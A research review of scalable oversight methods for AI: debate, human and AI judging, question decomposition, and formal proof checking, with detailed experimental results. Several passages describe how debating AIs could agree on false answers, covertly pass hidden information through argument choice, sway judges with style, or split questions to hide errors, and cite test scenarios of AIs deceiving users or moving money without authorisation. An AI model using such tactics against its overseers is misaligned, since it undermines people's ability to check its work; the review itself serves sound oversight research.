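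Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-AI protocol can work for every calculation that uses human judgement. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the judge has to check them all. Their protocols also need an exact description of the calculation in advance, while debaters can build their arguments as they go. So debate may still be better for open-ended questions.

### When honest play doesn't win

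Debate can fail completely if the truth is even slightly harder to argue for than a lie. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a debate in which AIs that know which of two answers is right take turns choosing one. Each AI mainly wants the judge to pick its answer, but also slightly prefers the judge to be right.

Suppose two AIs are asked a question on which the false answer would beat the true one in a debate. The first AI therefore gives the false answer, and the second agrees because it would lose if it argued for the true one. With no disagreement to judge, the judge accepts the false answer.

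Adding a third AI reverses the result. The answer that at least two of them choose then wins, so a small difference in how easy each answer is to argue for no longer matters, and the AIs' slight preference for the judge to be right leads all three to tell the truth. But if the truth is slightly easier to argue for and the AIs slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, adding a third AI makes them switch from telling the truth to lying. Real AIs won't follow these strategies exactly, but the model shows that having two opponents isn't enough to ensure an honest debate.

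Opposition can also hinder learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which opposed debaters can't learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts, but cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes.

Even when the verdict is right, a debater can influence what else the judge learns. There are usually many accurate ways to win a debate, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an AI can choose among them to pass on information unrelated to the question. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to look for small errors that persist over several rounds, which adds to the judge's work.

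## Do non-experts judge better after an AI debate?

Non-experts generally judge better after a debate than after hearing one AI argue for an answer that may be wrong. The benefit is largest when the debaters can quote a text that the judge hasn't read, and it is less reliable when the judge already has the facts. A debater's style can also sway the judge towards a false answer.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

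Debate did not help judges in the earliest experiments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds to choose an answer, too little time to read the story. They did better when they also saw short extracts the writers had picked, but adding the writers' arguments did not help further.

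One possible reason was that the writers had never responded to each other. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% with only the story and the extracts.

Debate first helped when judges couldn't see the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, who could read the story and reveal short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Judges were right 84%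 of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

The judges' mistakes suggested that debate would improve with better debaters. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from the consultant obscuring the evidence, and a more skilful consultant would presumably obscure it better.

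Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the experiment with stronger AI debaters. Human and AI judges answered two-way questions about stories they couldn't see:

| Help given to the judge | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In further tests with AI judges, the researchers made the debaters and consultants more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. As persuasiveness increased, judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy.

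Any kind of help looks good more easily when judges can't see the source, because someone who hasn't read a story can do little better than guess, and almost any genuine quotation is useful. Human judges' accuracy rose 18 points with a consultant who was lying half the time, and debate added 10 more. Those 10 points are still valuable because a single adviser can quote accurately but leave out the passage that matters, and an opponent in a debate has a reason to supply it.

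Many checkers can see all the information but lack the skill to judge it. A person who can't program may have all the code on the screen and still not know whether it works. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But according to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the effects were weak or absent where the judge could see all the information.

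### Judges who already have an opinion

People also already have views on many questions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether specific claims were true. One claim was about how well homemade masks block the virus compared with surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds.

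| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points. The 15.2% improvement that the paper's abstract reports for mainstream judges is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy. Much of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their scores.

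Consultancy barely changed judges' average accuracy because large gains and losses cancelled out. The detailed results imply that a consultant who argued for the right answer raised judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, while one who argued for the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly found that, in one-sided conversations with people who were unsure of the answer, AI models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths.

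Debate's advantage over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would give higher average accuracy than debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time, though people would still catch only 37% of the consultant's errors.

This makes consultancy a poor stand-in for an ordinary chatbot, which usually gives its own best answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also points out that forcing a model to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give can make the consultant artificially weak. *Confirmation bias* reports a tougher comparison, in which 192 people answered hard questions in fields such as law and surgery while chatting with an AI. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who used it were right 69% of the time. Others also read a short AI-written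 argument for each answer and scored 73%. That was not significantly different from the AI alone, so they could have done as well by copying its answers.

Consultancy is more informative about an AI that is trying to mislead. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case for training on human ratings. A rater facing such an AI has no reliable adviser to copy, so a method that halves the number of people talked out of a correct answer is useful. Rahman's mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

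### Unfamiliar topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used topics on which most people have only vague beliefs, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. In the human experiments, 507 participants each judged one question. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a hidden text to quote.

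Participants first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it had funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. After reading three short rounds of debate about the two statements, participants chose again.

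The researchers wanted about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, so that debate could both correct people and mislead them. When the groups were uneven, they randomly dropped some responses. The starting scores therefore partly reflect the study's design and don't show how much the public knows.

| Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
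| Debate, true general belief | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate corrected far more judges than it misled. Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, and only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it. With consultancy, about as many judges switched to the right answer as away from it. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than debate did, although they were no more accurate.

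But 57.6% is a low score when there are only two options. With 92 people, it isn't statistically distinguishable from the 50% they would get by guessing. Judges who started with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after reading the debate. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which gave it more room to improve.

Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of ten points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect here than the sixteen points in the headline result.

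After the debate, another group answered a question about a different aspect of the topic and scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on their original question. They may have learned something general about the subject, but the difference could also be due to chance.

The judges' confidence partly indicated whether they were right. Among those who read a debate about their own question, answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time. These made up only 28% of the answers, so an organisation that relied on them would need another way to settle the rest.

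### Panels of judges

Asking several people to judge the same debate seems to help further. Carro and colleagues grouped judges into 72 panels of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. Under a simple majority vote, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The arithmetic of voting explains much of this. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

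*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

This is about 65% when *p* is 60%, but about 43% when *p* is 45%. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency. Before the debate, most individual answers leaned slightly towards the wrong statement, and voting strengthened that lean. After the debate, they leaned towards the right one.

Combining judges' votes doesn't help on questions where the debate leaves most people wrong. When at least two of a panel's three judges had started with a false general belief, the confidence-weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the other panels. The researchers assembled the panels from answers they already had, so the result isn't independent evidence that debate works. Weighting votes by confidence changed the number of correct panels by only two out of 72, too few to show that it is better than a simple majority.

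Letting judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy. In groups of two to four, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after a discussion of up to ten minutes. An organisation with three judges would do better to have them vote separately, which also takes less of their time.

### AI models as judges

If AI models could judge debates as well as people can, nobody would have to read the debates. In Khan's experiment, debate raised the accuracy of both AI judges and people by 28 points, though the AI judges' final score was lower. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 69.8% as a judge, about the same as people. It scored 78.5% when instructed to judge as a person with a particular background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew.

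The results on Carro's unfamiliar topics were much less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could have been chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Most of these judges started with high scores, probably because the facts were in their training data, so the debaters had little to teach them, but that doesn't explain why a debate would make a model less accurate.

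*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the stronger model in each pair debating and the weaker one judging. The judge could see the whole problem. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed. Neither copy had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

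Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. One judge worked out its own check in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on AI judges, a company could test whether its critic is better than its judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge still does its own checking when it has a critic.

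The models' rebuttals hardly mattered. Removing them from the successful pairs left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an AI judge was also equally accurate after one round and after two. On hard questions, it scored 65.7% after a debate, 62.0% after two separate one-sided cases and 56.7% after a single one. Reading both sides therefore improved accuracy more than reading their responses to each other. This may not apply to people, since neither Rahman nor Carro tested human judges who read only the opening statements.

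Panels of AI judges were also less useful than panels of people. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges true or false beliefs about the topic and had them vote or discuss the debate. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven produced no significant gain. When every judge was a copy of the same model, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Making such a panel reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

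### When one side has the better style

Debate is supposed to reward the side with the truth, but judges may also reward the side that presents its case better. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, who each read one debate about a detective story. Both AIs had the same facts, but one accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side presented its case in a way meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement.

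Verdicts moved by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the style, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). If a debate would otherwise have split judges evenly, about 59% would choose that side.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified which side had used the style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Spotting the style may protect people from being swayed by it, but judges were asked about it only after giving their verdict, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more ready to find fault with it.

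Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may just have been easier.

The 8.6 points show that style can affect verdicts, but not how often it would in practice. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, and they told the debaters which styles to use. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out flaws in the altered argument, which a real opponent would have a strong reason to do. But debaters trained to win might discover more effective styles than those tested. If both sides learned them, the effects might cancel out, but the experiment didn't test that.

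Carro's and Liu's results are compatible. Debate moved people about ten points towards the truth in one experiment, and style moved them almost as far in either direction in the other. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a dishonest debater with a better style could plausibly cancel most of the benefit of debate.

The kind of disagreement probably matters too. In the supersonic aircraft debate, one side could mention that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic plane. In the detective debates, both sides were interpreting the same evidence, so neither had a new fact that could settle the matter. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Better judges may just be more likely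 to look for physical evidence anyway, but asking all judges to look for it would be an easy improvement to test.

These experiments also left out two things that might make debate work better. Carro's judges were told not to look anything up, so when the debaters contradicted each other about a fact, the judges had to decide whom to believe. The theory recommends that debaters narrow the dispute to one small step, but in the human experiments they made general cases for their answers.

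The time debate takes also limits its use for the people it is meant to help. Rahman's judges spent about 11 minutes on each claim, while the raters in Jain's fact-checking experiment spent less than two and a half minutes on each sentence. At 11 minutes per sentence, checking a 100-sentence answer would take more than 18 hours, so a checker would have to save debate for the few claims that matter most.

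## Can a hard question be split into parts that a non-expert can check?

Splitting a question helps when each part can be answered on its own, like the separate lookups behind a factual question. It fails when the parts leave out the point of the original question, as happened in one recent experiment whenever people had to judge whether an AI was deceiving someone.

### Three small questions instead of a large one

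In decomposition, someone splits a judgement that is too hard for the checker into several that she can make, then combines the answers. Unlike debate, this doesn't need an opponent to pick the small step that the judge has to check.

Suppose an AI says that, according to a 300-page transport report, new bus lanes cut a city's car traffic by 12%. Instead of reading the report, a checker could answer three questions:

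1. What does the report say? The relevant paragraph says that car traffic fell by 12% on the streets with new lanes.
2. Did the AI copy the figure correctly? Yes, both say 12%.
3. Does the AI's conclusion follow? No. Drivers may have moved to other streets, so traffic in the city as a whole may not have fallen.

One "no" is enough to reject the claim. None of the questions requires knowledge of transport, and a different person could answer each one. The research organisation Ought (2020) tried this with short arguments for claims about film reviews, showing each participant one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. When people judged a claim as a whole, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. Judging the steps separately worked better, because people noticed implausible steps in some arguments for false claims.

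### From toy problems to whole books

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train AI by decomposition, which they named iterated amplification:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers.
4. The AI learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle starts again with the improved AI.

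To compare two designs for a transit system, a person might ask about usefulness, cost and risks, and then split cost into construction and maintenance. The split doesn't have to be efficient. The AI can keep improving as long as the person working with several copies of the AI does even slightly better than one copy alone, and human organisations often do better than individuals.

The experiments used five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a program rather than a person split each puzzle into parts. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. But as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, this is no evidence that people can split real tasks.

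*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) applied a similar idea to judging finished work, under the name recursive reward modelling. To rate a fantasy novel written by an AI, a person would normally have to read all of it. Instead, other AIs summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the character development, and the person uses their help to rate the novel. People train these helpers in the same way, on easier tasks.

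*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of decomposition on a realistic task at OpenAI. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then kept summarising the summaries until only one was left. During training, people judged each summary only against the text it was based on, so they didn't have to read the book. The researchers estimate that collecting data from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much.

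For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries out of seven. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a six and more than 15% a five, but on average the model's summaries were clearly worse than human-written ones and often read like lists of events. Current models can take in a whole book at once, but a person checking the summary still has to read the book or find a shortcut. The chain of summaries offers a shortcut, because a reader who doubts a fact can often trace it back to the original passage.

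### Giving people the parts the AI is unsure about

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on much more varied questions. Its 1,886 items covered specialist knowledge, factual research, long texts and deception. More than 420 online workers answered them with web search but without the researchers' AI assistance. On the main test items, the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

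The researchers then took 191 items on which the AI was least confident and had 59 other people work on them through "subtask delegation":

1. GPT-5-mini splits the question into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answers each subtask and states its confidence, from 0 to 1.
3. A person sees the subtasks and the AI's answers. She must answer every subtask on which the AI's confidence is below 0.8, and she may correct the others.
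4. GPT-5-mini combines all the answers into a final one.

People had to answer about a fifth of the subtasks. The next table shows how many final answers were right, by majority vote, on the 122 items the researchers hadn't set aside for calibration.

| Type of question | Items | People without assistance | Subtask delegation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact search | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long reading | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
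| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

Xu and colleagues report gains of 10 percentage points on fact search, 25 on long reading and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains total only eight questions, so they are weak evidence that delegation helps. Overall, people did worse with delegation than without it.

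Fact search fits the method best. To find out who won the US presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, a person can look up her birth year and then that year's election. People handled almost half of the subtasks on such questions, and the result was better than either people or the AI achieved alone. On long reading tasks, people handled only 0.5% of the subtasks, and delegation only matched the AI's own score. The gain over people working alone probably came from the AI reading the stories better than they did.

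The science questions often required several pieces of expert knowledge at once. On some of them, the AI answered every subtask with high confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion, so the person wasn't required to do anything. The drop from six right answers to one may be slightly exaggerated because the right option always came first in these questions, and people picked the first option 38.2% of the time, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions.

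### How the question about deception disappeared

For the deception items, people read a conversation or a record of an AI's actions and decided whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. With delegation, every final answer was wrong, while people without assistance got 9 of the 17 right. The paper's introduction understates this by describing delegation as bringing no gain on these items.

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weeds, groundcover plants and ways to keep cats away. In another case, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the AI answered all of them confidently. The subtasks covered the subject of each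 conversation but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

GPT-5-mini got 14 of the 17 items right when asked directly, so it could often recognise the deception, but it lost that ability when it split the question. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have been right about half the time, so the final answers probably didn't address the original question.

One possible remedy is to tell the AI what the parts are for. Xu and colleagues suggest recognising deception questions in advance and requiring certain subtasks, such as checking whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had the AI explain each subtask's relevance. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on items the AI got wrong.

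Another possibility is to keep the conversation whole and highlight the suspicious passages. The checker would then see the context and still know where to look.

### Two candidate answers instead of subtasks

The other form of assistance Xu and colleagues tested, "top-2 assistance", didn't split the question. Before answering, 46 people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on the same 122 items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. With majority voting, the number of right answers rose only from 43 to 47.

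| Individual accuracy | Without assistance | Top-2 assistance | Subtask delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Two-thirds of the extra correct answers under top-2 assistance came from questions the AI had answered correctly. The rise in the catch rate, from 19.3% to 24.6%, could be due to chance. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, people tended to take a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. They also seemed to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

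Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but people did no worse on the AI's errors than they did without assistance. The results show more clearly that two suggestions do little to help people catch errors. The researchers also suggest that delegation avoided over-reliance because participants didn't see the model's answers. This seems inconsistent with their description of the interface, which displayed the AI's answers on the screen. A more important reason may be that, under delegation, the AI wrote the final answer and people could not accept or reject it.

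### Errors between the parts

Each part of an answer can be right even when the answer as a whole is wrong. Suppose the AI had claimed only that the bus lanes reduced traffic on their own streets. The paragraph supports this, the figure matches and the conclusion seems to follow. But page 250 of the report might mention that roadworks closed those streets during the traffic count, and none of the three questions would lead the checker there.

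Even a statement with no false part can mislead. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about John fighting and breaking up with Marilyn, which can be literally compatible with the facts but still mislead if John had decided to leave before the fight. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence on splitting claims as mixed and found no criterion guaranteeing that the parts preserve the truth of the whole.

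One reply is to check the split itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one AI propose the parts and another point out what is missing. A critic that had read the whole report could mention the roadworks, and the checker could confirm this by reading one page. Misleading implications are harder, because the checker would have to judge whether the whole gives a false impression, and the split was supposed to avoid that kind of broad judgement.

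Parts can also lose their context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model in the book experiment saw only the local passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages to reduce such mistakes, but these can't show that a small detail in a mystery will matter later. They also don't help when resentment builds up through details each too minor for a chapter summary. Choosing the split to suit the text might solve some of these problems, but Wu and colleagues doubt it would solve them all.

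### Small errors that add up

If a checker judges each of 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated, the chance that she gets them all right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So she will misjudge at least one part about a third of the time. This matters less if the conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes, as with the stable arguments in prover-estimator debate. But in the book experiment errors accumulated, and summaries of whole books got lower ratings than any of the individual steps.

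Several people could vote on each part. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to have language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system collected answers until one was *k* votes ahead of any other, and it finished without a single error. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

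*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 98% and a lead of two votes, the chance of getting one part right is 99.96%. The chance of getting all 20 parts right rises from 67% to 99%, and the number of judgements rises from 20 to about 42. Harder parts need many more judgements. At 75% accuracy, roughly that of the unaided raters in Jain's fact-checking experiment, even a lead of five votes takes about 200 judgements and gives only a 92% chance of getting all 20 right.

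Meyerson and colleagues specified the steps in advance. Their method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Otherwise voting makes errors more likely, as it did in the panels of debate judges who tended to favor the wrong answer.

### Who chooses the split

GPT-5-mini seems to have left out the question of deception by accident. An AI that was trying to mislead could leave out a question on purpose, or hide an error among so many parts that nobody could find it, as happens with obfuscated arguments in debate. A critic could object to a bad split, but only if it noticed the problem and wasn't also misleading the checker.

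A person can do the splitting instead, as in iterated amplification, although Christiano and colleagues expect that the AI might take over this job too once it is good enough. The book experiment used a fixed rule that the model couldn't change.

For tasks that come up often, an expert could write the list of parts once. Hicks's categories of mistakes in legal summaries could serve as such a list. With enough time, the tenant from the first example could probably check everything on the list except whether the summary concedes something it shouldn't, which is no easier to judge as a separate question.

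## Which outputs can be checked without understanding how they were produced?

For some outputs, a computer can do most of the checking, however the AI produced them. Formal proofs give the strongest guarantee, followed in order by results that anyone can recalculate, code that passes tests, and exact quotations. A person still has to decide whether the computer checked the right thing.

### What a proof checker does

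A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. It can only read proofs written in a formal language, and translating a long proof into such a language used to take experts years. AI systems can now do it in days or hours. Lean is the checker used for most recent AI proofs. Its tools for building proofs are large and complicated, but a small component called the kernel makes the final check. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the soundness of the result therefore doesn't depend on the other tools being correct.

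Proof checkers can verify proofs that people struggle to check themselves. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired proof grew to more than 500 pages. It passed a formal check in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so people can now rely on the result without reading the proof.

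People who use Lean to check an AI's proof have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions of its terms, but not the proof itself. The user gives Lean's Comparator tool one file with the statement and definitions, another with the AI's proof, and a list of permitted axioms, which are statements the proof may assume. Without that list, a "proof" could assume what it was supposed to prove.

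Running the check can take more computing power than most people have. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London ran out of memory when he tried to check it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For proofs of this size, most people have to trust someone else's report that the check succeeded.

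### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In other words, for every number *N* there is a larger prime *p* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. Here are a correct and an incorrect way to write this in Lean:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)   -- correct
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)   -- incorrect
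```

The only difference is that an arrow, meaning "if … then", has replaced the first "and" sign (∧). The incorrect version is true if there is a number *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. Zero always works because it is never greater than *N*, so the condition about primes never applies. Lean would correctly accept this one-line proof, but the proof has nothing to do with twin primes.

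Mistakes that make a statement false are less dangerous than mistakes that make it too easy to prove. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so anyone who tried to prove it would fail and presumably look for the reason. If a mistake made the statement too easy instead, the proof could succeed without prompting anyone to look for the mistake.

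Some formal proofs are of a different theorem from the one announced. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

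Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The startup Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of an important kind of mathematical object. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the statement alone, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the proof's existence is by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. This makes sense for a classification because a wrongly defined group would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. The existence of a proof would not help catch the twin prime mistake.

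Checking a theorem is also different from checking the paper about it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI may repair or replace an argument to produce a proof that Lean accepts. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but someone who reads the paper to learn why could be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

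Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. This doesn't prevent a mathematician from confirming that a particular theorem is stated correctly.

### What people added to the proofs of autumn 2026

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question the computer scientist Leslie Valiant raised in 1979. The paper is 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). Anthropic said at the time that no human mathematician had checked the proof.

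Experts could still understand what it established. For a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables have many more terms. There is a well-known shortcut for the determinant, and the theorem shows that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent if you may only add and multiply. For an *n* × *n* table, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

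2^(*k* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

for some positive constant *k*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*.

The day after the release, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). He called it the year's most important result in his field so far, without waiting for anyone to go through the proof by hand. He also explained what doesn't follow from the result, which a proof checker can't do. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. But calculations that only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary computing, so the theorem leaves that conjecture open.

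OpenAI published its own formal proof of VP ≠ VNP about four hours after Anthropic's. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Because both reach the same result, they provide some further reassurance, mostly that neither company misstated the theorem.

Human review mattered more for a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI submitted an AI proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and a committee of five physicists and mathematicians reviewed it. The committee writes in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

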